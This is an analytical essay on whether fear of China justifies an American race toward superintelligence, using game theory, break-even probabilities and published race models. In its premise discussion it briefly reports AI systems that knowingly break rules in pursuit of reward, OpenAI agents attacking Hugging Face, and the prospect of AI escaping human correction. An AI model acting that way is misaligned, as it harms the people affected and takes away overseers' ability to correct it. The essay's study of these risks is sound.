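# Does fear of China justify racing for advanced AI? Threat beliefs and the ethics of competition

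## What is the argument that fear of China justifies racing?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many Americans in government and industry say the two countries are racing to build the most powerful systems. Some of them accept that such a race is dangerous but argue that the United States must run it anyway, because otherwise China would win and use its victory to dominate everyone else. Versions of this argument go back to about 2017. In September 2026, the American president, his treasury secretary and the speaker of the House of Representatives each cited China as a reason not to pause or restrict AI.

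The race is to build two kinds of system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Many experts expect it within a decade, and a few think it has arrived. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in almost every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or field mice. ASI could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successor, which would do the research better, and so on. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion.

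Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be first, which leaves less time and effort for safety. Restraint means deliberately slowing or limiting development so that safety work can keep up. A country that works hard on AI is racing only if it gives up safety for speed.

Coming first might be worth it if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Rendall and colleagues collect the ways analysts think ASI could provide one. It might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and either would leave the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. But the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against ASI, and others think spies would soon wipe out any lead.

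In ordinary commercial competition, a firm with the second-best model still sells it and may have the best one next month, but a state that lost a race for a decisive strategic advantage might never recover. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line, even between states, because knowledge leaks. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think a state could secure a lasting win only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, wreck its research or threaten it with annihilation.

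Arbel and Tokson allow one possible exception, which is that AI that improved itself might compound a small lead into a large one, though they expect limits on hardware and electricity to hold it back. Believers in a decisive advantage have exactly this case in mind, so the story of o1 and R1, which shows how fast rivals catch up with a product on public sale, does not refute them. A government might keep its strongest system secret, but its lead would then depend on whether it could also keep out spies, which Arbel and Tokson doubt.

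American politicians use the word "race" for both things. When Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", he was arguing against European-style rules for AI companies, and his point barely depends on superintelligence. The argument about domination has a stronger conclusion and needs more premises.

### The argument in premises

In full, it has six premises and a conclusion:

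1. Racing is dangerous.
2. China will race whatever the United States does.
3. Whoever wins the race gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. China, if it won, would use that advantage to dominate other peoples.
5. American racing lowers the chance that China wins.
6. No other means would lower that chance as well with less danger.
7. So the United States is right to race.

Premise 1 separates the argument from plain enthusiasm for AI. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race. The United States might lose, and the fear of losing might cause a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Humanity might also lose control of AI, with systems pursuing their own goals and humans no longer able to correct them. As evidence for the last danger, they cite systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, including the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They also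 cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds to power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Neither piece of evidence yields a probability of catastrophe, but anyone who makes the argument has conceded that the probability is not negligible.

The premise that American racing lowers China's chances is open to question. If knowledge leaks as Arbel and Tokson describe, each American advance also helps Chinese laboratories, so extra speed adds less to the American lead than it seems to. The premise about other means is also open to question, since a government could try to slow China by withholding chips, or seek an agreement under which both countries slow down.

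Even if all six premises are true, the argument is missing a step. Racing increases one danger to reduce another, so it is justified only if the reduction outweighs the increase. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of defense, made that comparison openly when he ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between an AI system's goals and human ones. He was talking about military AI in general. It is much harder to judge whether the same is true of superintelligence, where imperfect alignment could mean a permanent loss of control.

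### Who has made it, and in what words

The early warnings were about markets and weapons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea of an AI race with China, begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

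The idea of a decisive strategic advantage reached the top of the US government under President Biden. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and it came to treat control of chips as the way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

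Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, stated the fear of China bluntly in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China, and not the West, "wins global AI dominance". He feared this because he believed the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to spread that use across the world. *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (Guzman, 2023) reports that he wanted companies and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", an aim he summed up as "We win, they lose." But in the same essay he compares the chance of AI deciding to kill people to the chance of a toaster doing so. Andreessen therefore rejects premise 1, and since he thinks moving fast doesn't make AI less safe, he hardly needs a Chinese threat to justify it.

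A year later, in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner centred the argument on AGI itself. In his widely read essay "Situational Awareness", he called AI a decisive strategic technology and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. He also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which suggests he did not think it had fully done so yet. In the same year, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals.

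In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote its purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", had a broader aim. It declared the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, on the grounds that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the standards and gain profits and military benefits. This argument is closer to Cruz's commercial contest than to Aschenbrenner's struggle for survival. Vice-President J. D. Vance, however, worried that if America paused to work on safety, its people might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

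Three senior US officials invoked China within a single week of September 2026. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told an audience in Washington that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* took the remark to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so it may not be a considered estimate of the danger. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for slower development. Asked about regulation on CNN the next day, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, warned that "China will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). On 14 September President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according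 to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

Trump's position resembles Andreessen's more than Hegseth's. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", alongside his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Axios text reproduced in a Drudge Retort post, *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026). He added that the United States was already ahead of China and everyone else. A lead, if it is real, weakens the case for haste among people who take the danger seriously, because the leader can give up part of it to work on safety and still come first.

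By November 2026, Bessent was describing a dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence in which the two governments would share practices for testing advanced models and discuss serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.

### Two beliefs about China

NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." This is a belief about what China will do. He also told a House committee that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, which is a belief about what the winner would do afterwards. People who make the argument tend to move from one belief to the other without saying so,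 but either can be true while the other is false.

The argument requires believing both that China will race even if the United States holds back and that China would dominate other peoples if it won. Suppose China will race but would not dominate anyone if it won. It would gain markets, prestige and influence, and Americans would have reason to mind, but they would have much less reason to accept a greater risk of losing control of AI to prevent it. Now suppose a victorious China would dominate other peoples, but China will race only if it expects the United States to do so. Then the United States has a way to avoid Chinese domination without racing, by persuading China that it will hold back, and racing may start the Chinese programme it fears.

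Needing both makes it weaker than either belief taken alone. The probability that China will race and would dominate is

P(races and would dominate) = P(races) × P(would dominate, given that it races).

In a hypothetical example, an official who is 70 per cent sure that China will race, and 50 per cent sure that it would go on to dominate if it did, should be 35 per cent sure of both. People easily feel surer than that because they count evidence for one belief towards the other. A large Chinese programme supports the belief that China is racing, but it is much weaker evidence that China would dominate, since a frightened state would build the same programme as an aggressive one.

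The evidence also differs in kind. Spending, chip purchases and official plans help show whether China is racing now. Predicting what its leaders would do with a power no state has ever held means judging a situation that does not yet exist, and those leaders may not yet be in office.

### Two games

Game theory can show simply what depends on these beliefs. In this model, the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell of the tables gives the American ranking first, then the Chinese.

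In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting, here by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining itself. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same reasoning holds for China, so both race and end with 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust would not help them, because an American government certain of Chinese restraint would race even more gladly.

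A trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, differs in a single respect. Each side now likes mutual restraint better than winning alone:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best American reply is restraint if China restrains itself (a payoff of 4 against 3) and racing if China races (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. Which one results depends on what each country expects the other to do, so a government that would much rather not race may race purely from fear.

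The tables differ over whether winning alone is better than nobody racing, and premise 1 bears on that. If the danger of racing is mainly that the other side might win, winning alone is the best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If even the winner might lose control of what it has built, winning is worth less, and mutual restraint can become the best outcome. Someone who calls the danger of losing control a hoax therefore has reason to see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who takes it seriously has at least some reason to see a trust dilemma, and so to doubt that China must race whatever happens.

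Premise 2 amounts to the claim that China is a committed racer, a rival that will race whatever the other side does. That is true if China ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, but if it ranks them as in the trust dilemma, it is a conditional racer, which races only if it expects the other side to race. The two look alike from outside once both countries are racing. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this is why it is so determined to lead in AI. A conditional racer would say this, but a committed racer could too, and one commentator's remark proves little about what the government thinks.

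The belief about domination affects another number in the tables, the 1 that the United States gets when it restrains itself and China races. If a Chinese victory were merely disappointing, Americans might prefer it to a race between two hurried programmes. The 1 and the 2 in the right-hand column would then swap, and restraint would be the better American choice even if China were certain to race. Rankings don't show how much worse one result is than another, which an uncertain government needs to know before it can choose.

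### Starting a race and joining one

Both games leave out the order of events. Premise 2 is the same whether a state joins a race that its rival is already running or starts one while its rival is not racing, but the argument for racing is not equally strong in both situations.

One reason is how much danger the state itself adds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of losing control of AI is 2 per cent if nobody races, 10 per cent if one country does and 15 per cent if both do. A country that joins a race adds 5 points to the danger. A country that starts one adds 8 if the other stays out and 13 if the other follows. Most of the people who bear this added risk live in neither country and had no say in it. The figures could be different, since a country racing alone might take its time, and then the second entrant would cause most of the haste. But a state that joins can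 at least say truthfully that much of the danger existed before it joined.

Starting a race is also harder to justify than joining one because the starter has weaker evidence. A country that joins has seen its rival race, while a country that starts has only a forecast, and starting may make that forecast impossible to check. If the United States races first and China follows, China's racing will look like confirmation of the fear, even if China would otherwise have held back. Restraint allows the forecast to be tested and leaves the United States free to race later if the fear turns out to be right.

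Defenders of racing have a serious reply to this. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a state that waits for proof may get it too late to catch up. The strength of this reply depends on premise 3. If rivals can catch up as quickly as DeepSeek did with R1, starting late does little harm. But if AI that improves itself in secret can turn a few months' lead into a permanent one, a state that starts late might never catch up, and the secrecy would also make it hard to see that its rival had begun.

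Sources disagree about whether the United States would be joining a race or starting one. The White House wrote in 2025 as though the race were under way. Rendall and colleagues find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advise Washington to avoid provoking an unnecessary race. Both descriptions can be accurate, because they concern different contests. A country can join the existing competition for chips, customers and military software and still start the race to superintelligence.

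## How probable must the rival's hostility be before racing is justified?

A government may not know whether its rival is a committed or a conditional racer. If it holds back against a committed racer, it improves that rival's chance of winning. If it races against a conditional one, it starts a race that neither side wanted. How sure it must be that the rival is committed before it races depends on which mistake would do more harm.

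### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that the rival is a committed racer. Let G be what a government gains by racing, instead of holding back, against a committed racer, and let L be what it loses by racing against a conditional one. Racing then gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It has the higher expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) when

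pG > (1 − p)L.

Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so the break-even probability is

p* = L / (L + G).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p* is 50 per cent. If racing needlessly is three times as bad as wrongly holding back, p* is 75 per cent.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and only one of its figures comes from a published model. It scores outcomes from the American side: 100 for winning safely, 90 for mutual restraint, 30 for Chinese domination and 0 for extinction. These scores have meaning only through the gambles they imply. A government that scores domination at 30 would be indifferent between certain domination and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of winning safely and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

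Suppose that a race between the two countries carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which the example counts as extinction, and that each side is equally likely to win if catastrophe does not come. The 15 per cent is the figure that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, use for the risk of racing. No survey produced it. They settled on it after looking at median forecasts of extinction of about 5 per cent, and at an older survey in which experts gave 31 per cent to bad or extremely bad outcomes. The mutual race is worth

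0.85 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30) = 55.25.

If the United States holds back while China races, suppose that China wins and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, because a country racing alone is in less of a hurry. That is worth

0.9 × 30 = 27.

Against a committed racer, racing yields 55.25 instead of 27, a gain of 28.25. Against a conditional racer, who would have held back, it yields 55.25 instead of 90, a loss of 34.75. Racing therefore breaks even when the probability that China is a committed racer is 34.75 / (34.75 + 28.25), or about 55 per cent. On these figures, the United States should race only if it thinks the probability is higher than that.

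The example assumes that a conditional racer quickly notices that the United States is racing and catches up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which sets up a similar calculation for breaking an agreement, puts the first defector's chance of winning near one half if the other side detects the breach at once, and possibly much higher if it does not. If a head start gave the United States an 80 per cent chance of winning against a conditional racer, L would fall to 16.9 and the break-even to 37 per cent, so racing is most tempting when a government can hide it.

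### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | G | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.25 | 34.75 | 55% |
| Domination as bad as extinction (0) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 53% |
| Domination much milder (70) | 9.25 | 17.75 | 66% |
| 80% chance of winning the race | 46.1 | 16.9 | 27% |
| 20% chance of winning the race | 10.4 | 52.6 | 83% |
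| 40% risk of catastrophe in a mutual race | 12 | 51 | 81% |
| Mutual restraint almost as good as winning (99) | 28.25 | 43.75 | 61% |

Assuming that domination would be worse barely lowers the break-even, even though much of the argument for racing dwells on how terrible domination would be. This is because a racer can lose. A worse defeat makes it more dangerous to hold back against a committed racer, but also more dangerous to provoke a conditional racer into a contest that the United States has an even chance of losing. Someone who cares only about avoiding domination faces a 42.5 per cent chance of it by racing. By holding back, they face a 90 per cent chance if China is a committed racer and none if it is not, so they break even when 0.9p = 0.425, at about 47 per cent. Even an official who thinks enslavement worse than extinction could therefore get the break-even below 47 per cent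 only by disputing these odds.

The probability of hostility needed to justify racing depends most on the chance of winning, falling from 83 per cent to 27 per cent as that chance rises from one in five to four in five. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make the same point with a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may sensibly run, but two runners who start side by side would do better to call the race off if they can. Goldstein and Salib conclude that news of China catching up is a reason to race less, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder.

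They also consider the objection that AI competition may have momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. That would give a leader more reason to press on, but would add little reason for a country that is level with its rival. But the example leaves out the leader's option of trading some of its lead for safety. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the mutual race is worth 73.1 to the United States. If it slowed down enough to cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, and its chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, the race would be worth slightly more, at 75.05.

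If the risk of catastrophe is above about 58 per cent, a mutual race is worth less to the United States than the 27 it gets by letting China race alone, so no value of p justifies racing. If AI carried no risk of catastrophe, the break-even value of p would still be 42 per cent, because the United States might provoke a conditional racer into racing and then lose.

Scoring mutual restraint at 90 implies that the United States would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of extinction to turn mutual restraint into certain victory, which few governments would admit. A government that would accept only a 1 per cent risk should score mutual restraint at 99, which raises the break-even probability to 61 per cent. Someone who expects a pause to bring years of tension and cheating would give mutual restraint a lower score, and at 70 the break-even probability is 34 per cent.

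### The chance that the winner would dominate

So far the example has treated a Chinese victory as certain domination. A government unsure of that should replace the 30 with an average:

value of a Chinese victory = d × (value if China dominates) + (1 − d) × (value if it does not),

where d is the chance that a victorious China would dominate other peoples. Suppose that losing to a China that did not dominate anyone would be worth 80, a costly defeat in markets and influence. With d at 50 per cent, a Chinese victory is worth 55 and the break-even rises to 60 per cent. With d at 20 per cent, it is worth 70, which is the milder case in the table, and the break-even is 66 per cent.

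The two beliefs about China therefore enter the calculation in different places. The probability that China will race regardless is p, while the probability that it would dominate affects how bad losing is expected to be. The official who was 70 per cent sure of the first belief and 35 per cent sure of both should compare the 70 per cent with 60 per cent, the break-even when d is 50 per cent, and on these figures should race. Comparing the 35 per cent with the break-even would count the doubt about domination twice, because the break-even already allows for it.

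Different sets of possible outcomes can also have the same average value. A Chinese victory is worth 30 if it means certain domination worth 30, but also if it means a 62.5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction and a 37.5 per cent chance of an ordinary defeat worth 80. The break-even is the same in both cases, but in the second a government could do a lot of good by changing what a victorious China would do, for example through guarantees that both sides exchange in advance.

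### Treating the threat as certain

Politicians who say flatly that China will not pause are setting p to 1. The term (1 − p)L is then zero, so racing is justified whenever G is greater than zero, regardless of how good mutual restraint would have been or how much damage an unnecessary race would do. In the footrace, this amounts to removing the option of calling the race off, and Goldstein and Salib agree that two runners without that option should run as hard as they can.

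A mistake about p can lead to a large loss. Suppose the evidence supports a p of only 40 per cent. Racing is still worth 55.25, but restraint is worth 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 90 = 64.8. A government that races because it treats 40 per cent as certainty therefore loses nearly ten points, a third of the distance between domination and extinction on this scale.

A government that is certain of its rival's hostility will also accept more danger. If p is 50 per cent, racing is worthwhile only while the risk of catastrophe in a mutual race stays below 10 per cent. At 70 per cent the limit is 29 per cent, and at certainty it is 58 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, which would amount to "global Russian roulette". The example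 shows how a calm official with no hatred of China could come to accept such a risk because their estimate of p had gradually risen to 1.

Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged whatever the evidence, so someone who is certain that China is hostile could never correct that belief by following the rule. They would have to interpret a Chinese offer to slow down as a trick.

Defenders of racing might answer that p is close enough to 1 for the difference not to matter. That would be fair if p were 95 per cent, since the break-even in most rows of the table is well below that. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. It rejects that certainty, arguing that "No actor is guaranteed to race" and that a state can influence whether its opponent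 does. But even if p is not 1, it could still be 80 or 90 per cent, which would be enough to justify racing on the original figures.

### Are the numbers invented?

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and some critics think nobody could. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about estimates of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the odds of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no theory from which to derive the odds, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

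Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Track records cannot show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if a forecaster were perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent, detecting this fault with a standard scoring rule would take roughly a hundred million forecasts. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are the ones who go to work on it.

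This is a good argument against trusting a figure like 15 per cent, or a break-even of 55, but a weaker one against the comparison. Suppose the experts were estimating the risk in a mutual race, and the risk from a country racing alone is two-thirds as high, as in the example. Raising the estimate nearly fiftyfold, from 0.25 per cent to 12 per cent, would move the break-even from 42 per cent to 53. Forecasters' estimates can differ by a large ratio but only a few percentage points, and the difference in points is what matters here. Honest disagreement about the chance of winning, however, can reverse the answer.

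Whatever a government does also implies an estimate of p. If it accepts the scores in the example and races, it is acting as though p were above 55 per cent, even if nobody wrote a number down. "China won't pause" implies a probability too, and a more extreme one than any forecaster would defend. Stating the number at least lets a critic ask where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that China is bound to race is also controversial, and a government that acts on it exposes people to a danger they may not accept.

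In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus adds that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who turns out to be right. This holds for forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two, but it hardly applies to forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if they came true.

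Declining to give a probability can also turn into treating the danger as zero. James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot now conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues take him to be discounting the threat for that reason. They reply that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real risk. Grossi (2025) even argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no idea how well the barriers to an AI catastrophe would hold should assign it a higher probability than one might first suggest.

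Two numbers can express ignorance that a single probability would hide. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But you know of a star on only one face in six, which Lohn calls the degree of Belief, and as many as four in six could have one, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between the two measures how much you don't know.

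The same method suits p. Suppose an analyst assigns 20 per cent to China being a committed racer and 30 per cent to its not being one, and leaves the other half unassigned for lack of evidence. Belief is then 20 per cent and Plausibility 70 per cent. A break-even of 55 per cent lies between them, so the evidence does not settle whether to race, and an official who races anyway is guessing about the unassigned half. If the risk of catastrophe were 40 per cent, the break-even of 81 per cent would lie above the whole range, and the analyst could advise restraint without guessing. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly when experts contradict each other. Still, an honest range would improve on most of what politicians say about China and would show them what further evidence to look for.

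### What expected value leaves out

Expected value treats a gamble and a sure thing as equally good if their averages match. Restraint against a conditional racer brings a certain score of 90, while a mutual race brings a 42.5 per cent chance of winning, the same chance of being dominated and a 15 per cent chance of extinction. Goldstein and Salib point out that as a race gets closer, large gains and ruin both become more likely, so a risk-averse country should like it less. Scores based on choices between gambles already include some caution, since a government that dreads extinction will give domination a higher score. They do not capture the extra weight that some people give to the worst outcome simply because it is the worst. A government that treated every chance of extinction as twice its real size would need to be 67 per cent sure that its rival was hostile before racing.

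Judging a gamble by its average outcome is also easier to defend when the player can repeat it many times, because good and bad luck even out, but no one can play again after extinction. A race may also involve several such gambles, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think catastrophe could come at different stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. If each of three stages carried the 15 per cent risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach 39 per cent. If the risk from China racing alone compounded in the same way, the break-even would be 74 per cent.

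How much worse extinction is than domination depends partly on whose losses are counted. In the example, racing against a committed racer raises the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 47.5 points. Even for a government certain of its rival's intentions, racing is therefore the worse choice if extinction is more than nine and a half times as great a loss as domination. Under the original scores, it is less than one and a half times as great. Someone who counts all the future people who would never live could easily put the ratio above nine and a half, although someone who expects domination to last for ever will also count many of those people as harmed by domination.

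An American calculation leaves out the harm that racing may do to everyone else, including people who live in neither country, and that harm may be greater than the harm to Americans. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* observes that the whole world shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets supremacy, and infers that the rational move for each competitor is to ignore the risk. That inference goes too far, because Americans would die too, so the 15 per cent risk lowers the value of the race to the United States itself. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* objects that advocates of racing either assume that American values are superior to those of other countries or do not care which values would be good for those countries.

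An ally that welcomed an American victory as much as Americans do, and feared a Chinese one as much as extinction, would break even at a 53 per cent probability that China was a committed racer, close to Washington's own figure. A country with less to hope for from either winner might value an American victory at 50 and a Chinese one at 30, with mutual restraint still at 90. It would then want the United States to be 89 per cent sure that China was a committed racer before the United States started to race.

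## Do models of an AI race show that racing is rational?

In published models of an AI race, competition makes AI more dangerous. The models differ on whether a country that knows this should race anyway, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about defeat, catastrophe and restraint.

### How competition makes AI less safe

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses how safely to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

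A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by half of the small amount. The team therefore cuts safety until s × e falls to 1/2. With an enmity of 1, both teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. With an enmity of 0.5, neither gives up any safety. Game theorists call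 stable results like these Nash equilibria.

In this model, fear of a rival's victory itself increases the danger. If an American government becomes surer that China would dominate others, its enmity rises and it cuts more corners, even if nothing in China has changed. Extra competitors also increase the danger. With an enmity of 1 and the same ignorance, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five.

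Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the probability of disaster with two teams. In the last column, capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill counts for more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1, skill counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
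| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a team that knows its rival is close drops safety to stay ahead. In the last column, secrecy is safer than openness because under secrecy a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, while under openness teams become reckless whenever they are close.

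This result would count against having American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model. A lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. When decisiveness is low, the weaker country often wins anyway, so cutting corners gains a country little and both stay careful. The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness.

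Openness about capabilities then leads countries to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. By their formula, a country that gives up 15 points of safety against an equal rival at that level wins about 71 per cent of the time.

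They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have prevented the rush, as the model implies. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was far ahead, whereas in the model it would have slowed down. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

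A close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a country that is somewhat behind and very hostile may gamble on unsafe technology, and that the shared risk falls if it catches up. If that is right, American policies that keep China slightly behind could create more risk than parity or a very large lead would.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

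In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, somebody always builds the technology. A model can show whether racing is worthwhile only if it includes the option of holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that can each accelerate or stay cautious. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both also bear an expected harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of coming first, but a country that stays cautious while the other accelerates comes first with a probability x of less than one half.

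Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is larger than the gain, they are in a trust dilemma.

Suppose, using invented figures, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If accelerating also brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 15 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 200, the expected loss is 30 and the game is a trust dilemma. Two officials who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which game they are in if one thinks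 the catastrophe would be twice as bad as the other does.

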